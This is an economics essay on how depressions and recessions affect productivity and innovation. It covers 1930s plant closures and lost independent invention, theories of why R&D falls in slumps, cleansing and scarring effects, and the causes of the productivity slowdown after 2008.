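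The railways produced only about 6 per cent of the country's TFP growth between 1929 and 1941, so even if the slump caused all of their improvement, that would explain little of the total. Shops and wholesalers are harder to judge because their contribution was large. Bakker and colleagues credit better transport, better communications and bigger stores, none of which required a depression, although falling sales may have pushed shopkeepers to adopt them sooner.

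Other countries had depressions without such fast productivity growth. German manufacturing workers produced 60 per cent as much per hour as Americans in 1909 and 45 per cent as much in 1936, although Germany's slump was also severe. British manufacturing fell further behind too. These comparisons cover several decades, so they do not isolate the effect of the slump. But they fit the explanation Bakker and colleagues prefer, that the United States had a well-educated workforce, a lot of industrial research and strong competition before the Depression.

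### Which car plants closed

A slump can also raise average productivity without any plant becoming more productive. Suppose half of an industry's workers are in plants that make ten cars a year per worker, and the other half are in plants that make six. The average is eight. If the less productive plants close, the average rises to ten.

The American car industry went through a shake-out of this kind, and by 1933 it had 58 per cent as many plants as in 1929. Bresnahan and Raff (1991), in *Intra-Industry Heterogeneity and the Great Depression*, followed individual plants through the original census returns for 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. The plants that closed already differed clearly from the survivors in 1929. They tended to be less efficient, so their exit raised the industry's average productivity. Closures also caused a disproportionate share of the job losses.

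The slump closed many weak plants, but Bresnahan and Raff were surprised to find that production did not shift towards the cheaper producers among those that stayed open. A high-cost plant could survive for many reasons, such as having a parent company with cash in the bank.

Field accepts that plant closures raised productivity for a while, but thinks much of the effect would have disappeared as the economy returned to full employment, because weaker plants would have reopened or new ones started. There is little evidence of this in the car industry, where the number of plants rose only slightly in 1937 and 1939, so most of the closures seem to have been permanent.

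His claim that closures cannot explain national productivity growth is better supported. All makers of transport equipment, including cars, ships and aircraft, contributed only about 4 per cent of the country's TFP growth between 1929 and 1941. Their TFP grew by 3.6 per cent a year, less than half the 7.6 per cent of the 1920s. Car making improved much faster in the boom, when Ford and General Motors were competing for customers, than during the shake-out.

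### Do great innovations cluster in depressions?

The German economist Gerhard Mensch made a much bolder claim than Field. In *Stalemate in Technology* (1979) he argued that depressions bring on basic innovations, the kind that create whole new industries. He reasoned that in good times firms earn enough by making small improvements to existing products, but when those markets are full and profits fall, investors become willing to risk money on something radically new.

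Field uses Mensch's list of innovations and two others as evidence that the 1930s were inventive. Alfred Kleinknecht's list, which covers 1850 to 1969, peaks in the 1930s, most clearly for new products. Jacob Schmookler's list has a similar peak, mainly in the second half of the decade.

That timing is a problem for Mensch's argument, because the American economy was recovering for most of the later 1930s. Christopher Freeman, John Clark and Luc Soete made this objection in *Unemployment and Technical Innovation* (1982). They thought that new science, reviving demand and rearmament explained the innovations of the late 1930s better than desperation did. They also criticised how Mensch had chosen and dated his innovations. Television, for example, could be dated to 1939, when American broadcasters launched it, or to the late 1940s, when factories began making sets in large numbers. They argued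 that growth depends on when a new technology spreads and other firms build on it, which usually happens in an upswing.

Random timing also produces clusters. If basic innovations arrived by chance at an average of five a decade, any particular decade would have only about a 7 per cent chance of getting nine or more. Over the twelve decades of Kleinknecht's list, however, the chance that at least one decade would do so is about 57 per cent. When someone picks out the busiest decade and then looks for a cause, the cluster will often be due to chance.

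Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen tested for this in *Breaking the Waves* (2003), using a statistical model of events that arrive at random. They found that the rate of basic innovation changed over time and that innovations clustered somewhat more than expected by chance, but not in regular long waves. One peak in the 1930s is therefore weak evidence that depressions generally spur innovation, although it fits Field's narrower claim that this decade was inventive.

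### What the bank failures cost

Large companies could pay for their laboratories' research out of profits, but independent inventors needed outside money. These inventors produced around 70 per cent of American patents in the 1920s, and their work was often good. Patents filed between 1975 and 2000 cited 36 per cent of a sample of independent patents from 1928–29, compared with 25 to 30 per cent of those from firms with laboratories.

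Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, used bank closures to measure how badly the crisis hit each county, then compared patenting in harder-hit and less affected counties of the same state before and after the crash. Patenting by independent inventors had followed similar trends in both groups before the crisis. Afterwards it fell by 13 per cent more in the harder-hit counties and remained lower there for the next 70 years.

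Banks rarely lent to inventors directly, so Babina and colleagues treat bank closures as a sign that local investors had lost their money. Other measures of financial trouble gave similar results, but unemployment and falling retail sales did not. The decline was also larger in technologies whose industries depended heavily on outside finance. A shortage of money is therefore a more convincing explanation than a shortage of customers, although the two were hard to separate in the 1930s.

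Among independent inventors, the young and inexperienced suffered most, probably because they had smaller savings and fewer contacts. The losses were also larger among less important patents, so counting patents exaggerates the damage. Large firms in the hard-hit counties increased their patenting compared with large firms elsewhere, especially with young and inexperienced inventors. This suggests that companies hired people who could no longer afford to work for themselves. In the long run, later patents also cited these firms' work more in total.

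Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas (2014) help explain why company research held up. They studied firms with their own laboratories and, according to Babina and colleagues, found that the Depression did fairly limited damage to these firms' innovation, mostly in industries that relied heavily on outside finance.

The fast productivity growth that Field finds is compatible with the collapse of independent invention. The firms whose laboratories he describes were mostly large, and several, including Du Pont, General Electric and IBM, were profitable again well before the war. The loss of independent inventions in 1932 would also have had little effect on productivity by 1941, because new products take years to spread.

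The comparison between counties cannot show whether the country invented less overall. Inventors were already moving into large firms before 1929, as technology became more complex and more expensive to develop, so some of the loss would have come later anyway. Babina and colleagues think the crisis made the shift faster and harder to reverse by breaking up local networks of inventors and investors, which did not form again when the banks recovered. New companies in the hard-hit counties also patented less, so the damage was not limited to people working alone.

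## Do recessions clear the way for innovation or do lasting damage?

The Great Depression closed the less efficient car plants, which raised the industry's average productivity, but independent inventors also lost their backers. We can't tell from one slump which effect is typical. Economists have tested whether recessions since the 1950s helped or hurt, using yearly figures on company research and records of individual factories.

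### Why research should move into slumps

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought recessions made economies more efficient, describing them as "means to reconstruct each time the economic system on a more efficient plan" (quoted in Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2008, *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment*). Later economists turned part of this idea into the opportunity-cost argument. The opportunity cost of research is what a firm's researchers could have earned for it by doing other work.

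Suppose an engineer earns a firm 100 a year making goods in a boom but only 70 in a slump, because orders are scarce. A year of the engineer's research is worth 90 either way, since most of the benefit comes after the slump ends. Moving the engineer to research would therefore cost the firm 10 in the boom but gain it 20 in the slump. If every firm reasoned like this, research would rise in recessions, and each year of it would cost the economy only 70 in lost goods instead of 100.

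The argument works only if research uses people who could otherwise be working in production, and if they are as inventive in a slump as in a boom. Barlevy (2005), in *Why Don't Recessions Encourage More R&D Spending?*, argues that both conditions roughly hold. About 40 per cent of the wages in American research and development (R&D) go to support staff, who can move to production more easily than scientists can. The economist Zvi Griliches found that a given research effort produces about as many patents in recessions as at other times.

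### Research falls instead

Company research is procyclical, meaning that it rises and falls with the economy. Barlevy looked at American industry's inflation-adjusted spending on its own research between 1954 and 2002, and at the number of scientists and engineers it employed. At least one of these measures weakened in every recession except in the early 1980s, when research kept growing at its earlier rate. The employment figures are a useful check because spending could also fall if research became cheaper.

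*Intrinsic Business Cycles* (2013) lists several studies with similar results, including one of research by firms in the G7 countries between 1973 and 2000. According to *Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises* (2021), most firms struggle to keep up their research in a crisis because demand shrinks, cash runs short and the future becomes harder to predict.

National totals can mislead, though, because industries boom and slump at different times. An industry may do more research in its own slump while the rest of the economy is booming. Ouyang (2009), in *On the Cyclicality of R&D*, therefore followed 20 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1998. When an industry's output rose by 10 per cent, its research rose by about 1.4 per cent in the same year and by about 3 per cent over two years. The same-year link was only a fifth as strong as Barlevy's estimate for the whole economy,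 but it was still the opposite of what the opportunity-cost argument predicts.

Research can also fall while becoming a larger share of a firm's investment. If a firm cuts its spending on machines from 80 to 40 and on research from 20 to 15, it does a quarter less research, but research rises from 20 to 27 per cent of its investment. A rising share is weak support for the opportunity-cost argument, though some economists rely on it, because new ideas depend on how much research firms do. Censolo, in *R&D across Europe before and after the Crisis*, found no sign that the share rose when growth slowed in the countries on the European Union's periphery.

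### Do firms run out of money?

One explanation is that firms would like to do more research in a slump but can't pay for it, because their profits have fallen and banks are more reluctant to lend.

Aghion and colleagues use a simple model to show how limits on borrowing can make research procyclical, so that it rises in booms and falls in slumps. A firm can buy machines, which pay off this year, or do research, which pays off next year. It can spend no more than a fixed multiple of this year's earnings on research. Suppose that it wants to spend 10 in a boom and 12 in a slump, and that it earns 15 in a boom and 8 in a slump. If lenders let it spend twice its earnings, the limits are 30 and 16, so it spends the 10 and 12 it wanted. If it can spend only what it earns, it still spends 10 in the boom but only 8 in the slump, even though it wants to spend more in the slump.

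Aghion and colleagues tested this on about 13,000 French firms. Since 1992, French banks have had to report any firm that fails to pay a supplier, and every other bank can see the report. The researchers treated a firm as short of credit if it had missed such a payment in the previous year, which about 7 per cent of firms do. In the published version (2012), firms without credit problems invested more in research during slumps, but this pattern reversed as credit grew tighter. The reversal occurred only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few buildings and machines to offer as security. Firms short of credit cut their research sharply in recessions and did not raise it by as much in good years, so they lost research over the whole cycle.

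Firms that missed payments might simply have been about to fail, but the results did not change when Aghion and colleagues kept only firms that were still in their data four years later. A more serious limit is that they counted only the research spending that French firms could record as an investment. Total research spending probably swings less than their measure because it includes a lot of researchers' pay, which is steadier. Half of the firms also had about 30 employees or fewer, whereas in the United States, firms with at least 5,000 employees did 81 per cent of industry's own research between 1957 and 1998.

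The credit explanation fits large firms least well. Barlevy looked at American companies with at least $50 million in cash, and at those with a net worth of at least $150 million. Growth in their research dipped in every recession, even in the early 1980s, when national research spending did not slow. He also notes that firms retrain workers and replace machines mainly in slumps, although both cost money too.

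Barlevy's critics have two good replies. Ouyang notes that nobody knows how rich a firm must be before credit stops mattering to it. Aghion and colleagues add that in his later estimates, a firm's earlier cash flow did affect how its research responded to the business cycle. Even a firm with plenty of cash may face a higher cost of capital in a slump. According to R&D Today's summary of their paper, David Audretsch and four co-authors argue that shareholders then demand a higher return for taking risks, so managers reject research projects they would have approved in a boom.

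Ouyang tested the credit explanation another way. Credit limits should stop firms from raising research but not from cutting it. Research should therefore fall when demand drops, because money is short, and also when demand rises, because engineers are needed in production. To separate changes in demand from changes in technology, Ouyang used only the part of each industry's output that she could predict from national output. Research fell in both cases, as the credit explanation predicts. But the method assumes that national output moves because of demand, and new technology can also move it. When Ouyang compared output and research directly, research no longer responded differently to rising and falling output.

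### Do new ideas earn money for long enough?

Barlevy prefers a different explanation. A firm that patents an invention has to describe it, and rivals can learn from the description and develop something better. The inventor may then have only a few profitable years, and if those years fall in a slump, the invention may never repay its cost.

This changes the value of the engineer's research. Suppose an invention earns 55 a year in a boom and 30 in a slump, and a rival replaces it after two years. It is worth 110 if the firm launches it in a boom and 60 if the firm launches it in a slump that lasts two years. The firm should now put the engineer on research in the boom, when production would earn 100, and on production in the slump, when production would earn 70. If the invention lasted twenty years instead, two bad years at the start would cut its value by less than 5 per cent, and the original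 argument would hold.

A firm could do the research in the slump and keep the result secret until the boom. The economist Andrei Shleifer showed in 1986 that firms have a reason to do this. Barlevy replies that inventors tend to apply for patents soon after a discovery, probably because waiting is risky.

Barlevy (2007), in *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, accepts that some shift of research into booms may be desirable but thinks firms shift too much, and the waste could be large. In an earlier version of the model (2004), badly timed research raises the cost of recessions to society to about three times Robert Lucas's well-known estimate, which counted only people's dislike of an unsteady income. That figure depends on the model being right about why research falls in recessions.

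Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, tested whether the fear of imitation drives the timing of research. If so, research should be most procyclical where products go out of date quickly and patents protect them poorly. They combined company accounts from 1975 to 2002 with a survey that had asked firms about product obsolescence and patent protection, and reported results that fitted the theory.

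Those results did not hold up well. Van Ophem, van Giersbergen and colleagues (2018), in *The cyclicality of R&D investment revisited*, found that missing research figures had been recorded as zeros, which affected 38 per cent of the observations. A company that spent $5 million every year but left one year blank would seem to have stopped all its research and then restarted it. After they removed these cases, research was still procyclical, but the speed at which products went out of date and the strength of patents no longer made a clear difference. Dependence on outside finance mattered in only some of their estimates.

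The evidence for the credit explanation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the imitation explanation, at least for small and medium-sized firms. Neither fully explains why rich companies cut back. If governments made lending easier in a recession, they would help firms that are short of money but do little for firms that expect a new product to sell badly. Barlevy suggests subsidising research in recessions instead, but warns that firms could take the money and make little effort.

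The economic effects of inventions may also depend on their timing. Vukotic, Zubairy and Cascaldi-Garcia (2025) measure the importance of new patents by how share prices respond when the patent office grants them, and study how the effects of these inventions vary over the business cycle.

### The cleansing effect

Recessions also change which firms survive. Ricardo Caballero and Mohamad Hammour gave the best-known account of this cleansing effect in 1994. In their model, plants open with the latest methods and cannot update them later. When demand falls, the industry must cut output by opening fewer new plants or closing more old ones. Building a plant costs more when many firms are building at once, so some firms keep opening plants during the slump, and the oldest and least productive plants close. Their workers are then available to better plants.

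Supporters of this view claim only that if a recession is going to happen anyway, firms can reorganise more cheaply during it, not that recessions are good for people. Caballero and Hammour themselves pointed out in 1996 that the reorganisation can go wrong. In a healthy one, firms start creating jobs soon after others have destroyed them. If job creation falls and stays low, the people who lost their jobs remain idle.

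### The scarring effect

The cleansing argument assumes that the firms that fail are the unproductive ones. *The scarring effect of recessions* (Ouyang, 2009) starts from the fact that new firms do not know how productive they are and find out slowly, by trying to sell their products.

Suppose 100 new firms open and 30 of them are good, though nobody can yet tell which. In normal times, the bad ones learn over a few years that they can't make a profit and close, while the 30 good ones grow. In a recession, losses force half of the firms to close in the first year. If the closures are random, the country loses 15 good firms and 35 bad ones, though most of the bad ones would have closed anyway. Years after the recession ends, it has 15 good firms instead of 30.

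Ouyang built a model with both effects and chose its numbers to match American data on how often plants open and close and how much their productivity differs. In the model, the scarring effect was larger. This shows that scarring might outweigh cleansing with plausible numbers, but it isn't based on observations of the lost firms. In an early version of the paper (2005), she also argued that the cleansing view fits badly with the facts that output per worker rises in booms and falls in recessions, and that jobs created in recessions tend not to last long.

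A third mechanism is that recessions can keep workers in jobs that don't suit them. Gadi Barlevy suggested in 2002 that people usually reach the jobs that suit them best by moving between employers. Few employers are hiring in a recession, so a programmer doing clerical work stays there longer. Even if the recession closes the worst jobs, average productivity can fall because workers move into the best ones more slowly.

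Lack of credit can make the selection worse. In another model, from 2003, Barlevy assumed that the most productive businesses are also likely to be the most short of credit. A credit crunch then closes productive firms and spares less productive ones that need to borrow less. In Sophie Osotimehin and Riccardo Pappadà's model, by contrast, productive firms can survive larger losses before they have to close, so a shortage of credit weakens the cleansing effect but does not reverse it.

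The evidence from firms that start during recessions is mixed. According to Kellogg Insight's *Businesses Born in a Recession Tend to Start Smaller and Stay Smaller*, the economist Sara Moreira found that they earn more per employee than firms that start in good times. That fits the cleansing view, since only the stronger ideas seem to get started. But these firms also start smaller and stay smaller, which Moreira attributes mainly to weak demand. The economy therefore gains less from them than their productivity would suggest.

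### Which American plants closed

In *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger (2016) tested the cleansing effect with census records of American workplaces. Many jobs are created and destroyed even in ordinary years. Over about thirty years, new and growing workplaces created jobs equal to about 18 per cent of private employment each year, and shrinking and closing ones destroyed about 16 per cent.

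Foster and colleagues examined whether recessions speed up the movement of jobs between businesses. In the downturns before 2007, job destruction rose sharply and job creation fell only a little, so more jobs moved than usual. In the Great Recession of 2007–09, job creation fell by at least as much as destruction rose. Suppose that destruction normally runs at 16 per cent and creation at 18, a total of 34. If destruction rises to 20 and creation slips to 17, as in the older pattern, the total rises to 37. If destruction rises to 19 and creation drops to 14, as in the Great Recession pattern, the total falls to 33, and many of the people who lost their jobs cannot find new ones.

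They then tested whether the jobs moved to more productive factories by estimating the TFP of individual factories between 1981 and 2010 and following each one over the next year. In every period, less productive factories were more likely to close and more productive ones more likely to grow. In the earlier recessions, the advantage of productive factories widened as the downturn got worse, which is what the cleansing view predicts. The 2013 working paper describes this as a feature of the recessions after 1980. In the Great Recession, the advantage narrowed where the contraction was sharp.

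The cleansing effect therefore weakened in 2007–09 but did not reverse, because productive factories were still more likely to survive. Most of the change came from factories belonging to young firms, where Ouyang's theory would predict damage.

The banking crisis is the obvious reason for the difference, since young firms depend more on borrowing than old ones. Foster and colleagues mention other research showing that young and small firms suffered especially badly and that falling house prices played a part. Owners of small businesses often borrow against their homes. But the study includes only one recession of this kind, which was also deeper and longer than the others. Its productivity results cover only manufacturing, whereas many young firms are in services.

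### Does the kind of innovation change?

Firms can do less research in a recession but take more risks with it. Gustavo Manso, Benjamin Balsmeier and Lee Fleming found that American firms shifted their patenting towards fields new to them in contractions and back to familiar fields in expansions, most clearly in industries with large booms and slumps. This supports a narrower version of the opportunity-cost argument. When a firm's existing products sell badly, improving them is worth less, so the firm loses less by trying something else.

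A theoretical model in SUERF's *Innovation, industry equilibrium, and discount rates* leads to a similar prediction. When investors demand higher returns, established firms explore more, but fewer new firms enter. The two effects could offset each other.

However, established firms don't become more adventurous when they are short of money. Mezzanotti and Simcoe, in *Financial Frictions and Innovation Investment*, used census data that separate scientific research from product development. Companies that had more debt to refinance during the 2008 crisis cut R&D more, and almost all of these cuts fell on basic and applied research rather than development. This may be sensible for a company, because a product near completion will bring in cash sooner, but it is worse for everyone else, since basic research usually has more spillovers.

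Young companies funded by venture capital, which comes from investors who buy shares in risky new firms, also do worse in recessions. Sabrina Howell, Josh Lerner, Ramana Nanda and Richard Townsend studied four decades of American patents and found that these companies normally produce more and better inventions than other firms, but that their lead shrinks during downturns. The decline came mainly from companies whose investors fund only early-stage firms.

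Recessions seem to be better at spreading existing technology. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used online job advertisements to compare American cities after 2007. Employers in the cities that the Great Recession hit hardest raised their skill requirements more than employers elsewhere, and the requirements were still higher at the end of 2015. Firms that asked for more skills also tended to invest more in equipment. Employers can be choosier when many people are looking for work, but that would explain only a temporary rise. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession led firms to replace routine work with machines and better-trained staff sooner than they otherwise would have. Barlevy expected this kind of investment to rise in slumps, because a firm that installs a machine already on the market reveals nothing new to its rivals.

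## Did the 2008 financial crisis cause the productivity slowdown that followed?

Productivity has grown slowly in most rich countries since the mid-2000s. American productivity growth slowed before the 2008 financial crisis began, so the crisis did not start the slowdown there, but it may have made it worse. Firms that run short of credit cut their research, and in the recession of 2007–09 productive American factories lost some of their usual advantage over less productive ones.

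### How much productivity slowed

Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, estimated TFP for the market economy. This leaves out government, education, health care and real estate, where output is hard to measure. American TFP rose by 14 per cent between 1995 and 2007 but by only 2 per cent over the next twelve years. The main European economies slowed too:

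| Country | TFP growth a year, 1995–2007 | TFP growth a year, 2007–19 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.1 per cent | about 0.2 per cent |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 per cent | below zero |
| Germany | 1.1 per cent | barely above zero |
| France | 0.9 per cent | below zero |
| Italy and Spain | below zero | slightly further below zero |

The crisis cannot have started the decline in Italy and Spain, where TFP fell from 85 per cent of the American level in 1995 to 70 per cent in 2018. One common explanation is that the euro brought cheap foreign money into southern Europe and that much of it went to less productive firms.

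The exact growth rates are uncertain. Estimates of German TFP growth for 1995–2007 range from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent a year across five successive versions of the main European database. Fernald and colleagues think the slowdown itself is clear despite these revisions.

Companies also invested less after 2008, but Fernald and colleagues treat this mainly as a symptom of the slowdown, since a firm whose methods improve slowly has less reason to buy new equipment. They note that output grew slowly too, so firms had at least as much capital relative to their output as before. *Why is Productivity slowing down?* (Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues, 2021) gives investment more weight. The researchers compared the years after 2005 with the decade before in five advanced economies, where annual growth in output per hour fell by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. They traced most of this fall to slower growth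 in TFP and in capital per hour, and found no single underlying cause.

### Fernald's case for an earlier slowdown

John Fernald, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the business school INSEAD, has long argued that the American slowdown came from the end of a technology boom. From the mid-1990s, chips became cheaper, the internet spread and companies reorganised their work around computers. These changes raised productivity quickly but only for a time, because a shop, for example, can replace its paper stock records with a computer system only once.

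His main evidence is the timing. Statistical tests that don't assume a date find a change in American productivity growth after the first quarter of 2006. Another method puts it at the end of 2004. The recession began at the end of 2007, by which time TFP had been falling for nearly two years. TFP growth was even slower between the end of 2004 and the end of 2007 than between 2007 and 2019.

Evidence from the time, as well as hindsight, supports Fernald's dating of the slowdown. Papers published in 2006 and 2008 described slower productivity growth, and professional forecasters had begun to lower their long-run expectations before the recession.

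The reason the computer boom faded is less clear. Fernald and colleagues cite evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find, so research on chips, crops and medicines needs ever more people to maintain the same rate of progress. They also describe two theories in which the boom undermined itself. In one, computers let the most efficient companies expand into new markets until they were competing mainly with each other, which reduced the profit they could expect from further innovation. In the other, software is expensive to write but cheap to copy, so a newcomer has to spend heavily before it can compete with an established firm. Both theories fit the slowdown, but the evidence on timing doesn't depend on either.

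### How weak demand could slow technology

Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, attribute much more of the slowdown to the recession. In their model, firms pay both to develop new technology and to adopt it. When demand falls, firms gain less from a new method, so they do less research and take longer to adopt what others have invented.

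A short slump could then have long effects. Suppose inventors produce 100 new methods a year and firms have a backlog of 500 unused methods. Each year firms adopt a fifth of the backlog, or 100 methods, so the backlog stays the same size. If a slump reduces the share to 15 per cent, firms adopt only 75 methods in the first year and 79 in the second. Productivity growth slows immediately, but the unused methods still exist, and firms can catch up when sales recover.

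A cut in research affects productivity more slowly but does more lasting harm. If inventors produce 80 methods a year instead of 100, firms adopt only 4 fewer the following year, so productivity hardly changes at first. Two such years eventually leave the country 40 methods short, unless inventors later make up the lost work.

Anzoategui and colleagues estimated their model on American data and concluded that this mechanism caused a significant part of the fall in productivity after the Great Recession. Fernald and colleagues are sceptical because this kind of model always fits the data perfectly. In such a model, every movement in the economy is the result of some combination of shocks, so changing the model's structure can greatly change the answer.

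In the 2016 version of their paper, Anzoategui and colleagues found that in their model the slowdown before the recession depended critically on research becoming less effective, not on weak demand. This is close to the view that ideas were getting harder to find, so the disagreement is about how much the recession added to the slowdown after 2008.

### What the timing shows

If the crisis caused the slowdown, productivity growth should have fallen only after 2007, and fallen most where demand or credit fell most. If the end of the computer boom caused it, growth should have slowed first in the United States and a few years later in other countries, because new methods take time to spread.

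The American dates fit the end of the computer boom. A crisis in 2008 could not have slowed productivity in 2005.

The timing of Europe's slowdown fits both explanations, as Fernald and colleagues accept. TFP in Britain, France and Germany peaked in 2007, just before the crisis spread. But research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has found that changes in the productivity of American industries reach Europe after three or four years, and Britain's productivity acceleration in the 1990s also came several years after America's. An American slowdown that began around 2005 would therefore have reached Europe at about the time of the crisis, even if the crisis had not happened.

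Other evidence suggests that Europe's slowdown began before the crisis. *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?* (Fernald and Inklaar, 2020) points out that Europe's underlying TFP growth was already low before the crisis, and that Europe had stopped catching up with the United States after the mid-1990s. Britain was an exception and kept closing the gap until 2007, but *The UK Productivity Puzzle in an International Comparative Perspective*, also by Fernald and Inklaar, attributes most of its later slowdown to the slowdown in the United States. Tests also find no significant break after 2007 in the TFP of Britain, France or Germany relative to the American level. These tests are weaker evidence against an effect of the crisis than they may seem, because the crisis hit the United States too, and a comparison between countries cancels out any damage they shared.

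Fernald's argument is also limited because the three weak years before 2008 could have been a pause, and the crisis could have prevented a recovery. Fernald and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to the earlier trend, but accept that the recession may have worsened it in some countries. In 2017, IMF economists similarly concluded that the sharp slowdown added to an earlier one, and that the crisis did more lasting damage in continental Europe than in most other rich economies.

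The Covid-19 pandemic is a rough test of whether a severe shock changes the productivity trend. Output per hour jumped in the United States, Britain and the euro area in 2020 but was roughly back on its slow earlier trend by late 2022, although some commentators had thought that remote work and new digital tools had raised it permanently. But the pandemic did not cause a banking crisis, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a credit shortage. In the journal version of their paper, Fernald and colleagues (2025) still identify slower TFP growth as the immediate cause of the slowdown in output per hour.

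### Firms, counties and inventors

Economists cannot tell from national figures how much the crisis worsened a slowdown that was already under way, so they have compared firms and people that the crisis hit hard with similar ones that it hit less.

*Financial Frictions and the Great Productivity Slowdown* (Duval, Hong and colleagues, 2020) uses company accounts from many countries to compare firms whose finances were weak before 2008 with sounder firms. The weak firms' TFP growth fell by more after the crisis and stayed lower for years. The difference was larger for firms that faced a sharper tightening of credit, which suggests that bad management alone does not explain it. Duval and colleagues estimate that these financial weaknesses account for about a third of the productivity slowdown within firms.

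In a presentation of the same research, Hong, Duval and Timmer (2017) put TFP growth in advanced economies at 1.0 per cent a year before the crisis and 0.3 per cent after it. If all of that 0.7-point fall had happened within firms like those in the study, a third of it would be a little over 0.2 points a year, which is substantial but would leave most of the slowdown unexplained. This estimate could also be too high if sounder firms took customers from the weak ones and became more productive as a result.

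Research and development spending also grew more slowly in European firms that were probably short of credit, especially in industries that depend heavily on outside finance. Peia and Romelli (2019) found this in *Did bank lending stifle innovation in Europe during the Great Recession?*, which covers the crisis of 2008–09 and the euro area's government debt crisis of 2012.

The damage also reached firms whose own banks kept lending. Huber (2018), in *Disentangling the Effects of a Banking Crisis*, studied Commerzbank, a large German bank that cut its lending at home after losing money on international trading in 2008 and 2009. The cause of the cut lay outside the local economy, but counties that relied on Commerzbank might still have differed from others. To address this, Huber predicted each county's dependence on the bank from its distance to the nearest of three former head offices. The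 bank had these offices for a time after the Second World War, because the occupying authorities had broken it up.

In counties that depended more on the bank, even firms that borrowed elsewhere did worse, because their customers and neighbours were spending less and they lost some of the benefits of being near other thriving businesses. In the 2017 version of the paper, Huber found that output and employment stayed low after bank lending had returned to normal, and that innovation and productivity had fallen. A comparison between firms, like that of Duval and colleagues, can miss part of the damage because the sounder firms suffered too.

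The crisis also affected inventors through their own finances. Bernstein, McQuade and Townsend's *Do Household Wealth Shocks Affect Productivity?* (2021) compared American inventors who worked for the same company and lived in the same metropolitan area, but whose houses had lost different amounts of value. The inventors who lost more became less productive, and their work was worth less to their firms. Neither their employer nor the local economy can explain this difference, since both were the same.

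*Does Economic Insecurity Affect Employee Innovation?* (2017), an earlier summary of this research, reports that inventors whose homes lost value were less likely to patent in technologies new to their firm and combined ideas from fewer fields. The effect was stronger among those who had little home equity before the crisis and those with fewer chances of another job. Bernstein and colleagues think these inventors were afraid of defaulting on their mortgages. This fits with the idea that worried people choose safer projects, but it doesn't show how much invention the whole country lost, since some inventors rented or owned homes that kept their value.

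Together, these comparisons strongly suggest that the crisis harmed productivity, but they cannot explain why American productivity growth had slowed three years earlier.

### A lower level or slower growth?

Evidence from many earlier crises points to lasting losses of output. Cerra and Saxena (2018), in *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, summarise their estimates from 190 countries:

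- Balance of payments crises, in which a country cannot pay for its imports or foreign debts, lowered output by 5 per cent.
- Banking crises lowered it by 10 per cent.
- When both happened together, the loss was 15 per cent.

In their original paper, Cerra and Saxena (2008) found a partial rebound after civil wars but no significant rebound after financial crises. They also found that countries do not usually boom before a crisis. This matters because output can fall back from an unsustainable boom without lasting damage.

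A one-time loss, like a one-time gain, can take years to distinguish from a change in growth. After ten years, an economy that suffered a single 10 per cent loss would be about as far below its old path as one whose growth fell from 2 to 1 per cent a year, but only the second gap would keep widening.

The German counties fit the pattern of a one-time loss. In the 2015 version of his paper, Huber found that the lending cut reduced their growth for two years and left them on a lower path. American TFP growth, by contrast, stayed slow for more than a decade. A shock that only lowered the level of TFP should have stopped holding back growth within a few years. The long slowdown is therefore better evidence of a fading trend than of a credit shortage, unless lost research was still reducing the supply of new methods in the 2010s.

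It may have. Hardy and Sever (2020), in *Financial Crises and Innovation*, compared patenting in different industries after financial crises in many countries. After banking crises, patenting fell more in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, and the effect lasted ten years or more. They found no such effect after other kinds of financial crisis, which suggests that bank credit was the cause. ITIF (2020), an American technology policy institute, puts the extra fall at 9.3 per cent over the first four years.

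Hardy and Sever's data cover 1976 to 2006, as one of them noted in a comment on Marginal Revolution's *Crisis Innovation* (2020), so the 2008 crisis is not included. Their study compares industries, so it also cannot show how far total patenting fell. Like the results for American counties in the 1930s, it shows that banking crises can affect invention for a long time, but not how much of a national slowdown they explain.

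Output can also fall permanently without any loss of technology. Fernald and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Oulton and María Sebastiá-Barriel, who found that financial crises permanently lowered output per person in rich countries, mainly because fewer people worked, while TFP usually recovered. In developing countries, crises also reduced TFP. Fernald and colleagues also cite a study of the deepest recessions in 18 advanced economies since 1970, which found lasting losses of output, jobs and capital but no loss of TFP within industries. However, a study of 17 rich countries found that tighter monetary policy had long-lasting effects on TFP and little effect on hours worked.

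The 10 per cent loss after a typical banking crisis therefore does not mean a 10 per cent loss of technology. The 2008 crisis most likely worsened a slowdown that had already begun in the United States. It probably contributed more in parts of Europe, where credit problems lasted longer, but the timing there does not show how much more.

### Technologies that kept advancing

Some important technologies advanced quickly while TFP hardly grew. Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007, and smartphones spread to most adults in rich countries over the next decade. Companies began using cloud computing, renting computing power over the internet instead of buying their own machines. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Large companies soon funded much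 more research on the method, often from their own profits.

TFP can miss such advances because it averages over the whole economy. In Britain, TFP grew by 7.8 per cent a year in telecommunications and information between 1997 and 2020, but by only 0.6 per cent in the market economy as a whole. The 7.8 per cent figure depends on how statisticians measure prices. Their previous method gave 2.8 per cent, and the revision came mainly from a new price index that falls quickly.

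New technology also takes time to affect other industries. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and in the 2010s few firms outside the technology industry had found a use for deep learning. Economists may also miss some of the benefits, such as a free phone map that replaces one people used to buy.

Another possibility is that companies were investing in things that statisticians don't count, such as training and new ways of organising work. When Fernald and colleagues included a broader range of these investments in their estimates of TFP growth between 1999 and 2017, American growth was about the same or slightly lower, and growth in Britain, France and Germany was modestly higher. They also cite two studies that found little evidence that measurement had become worse. Goldin and colleagues, however, include mismeasurement as one of several causes of the slowdown.

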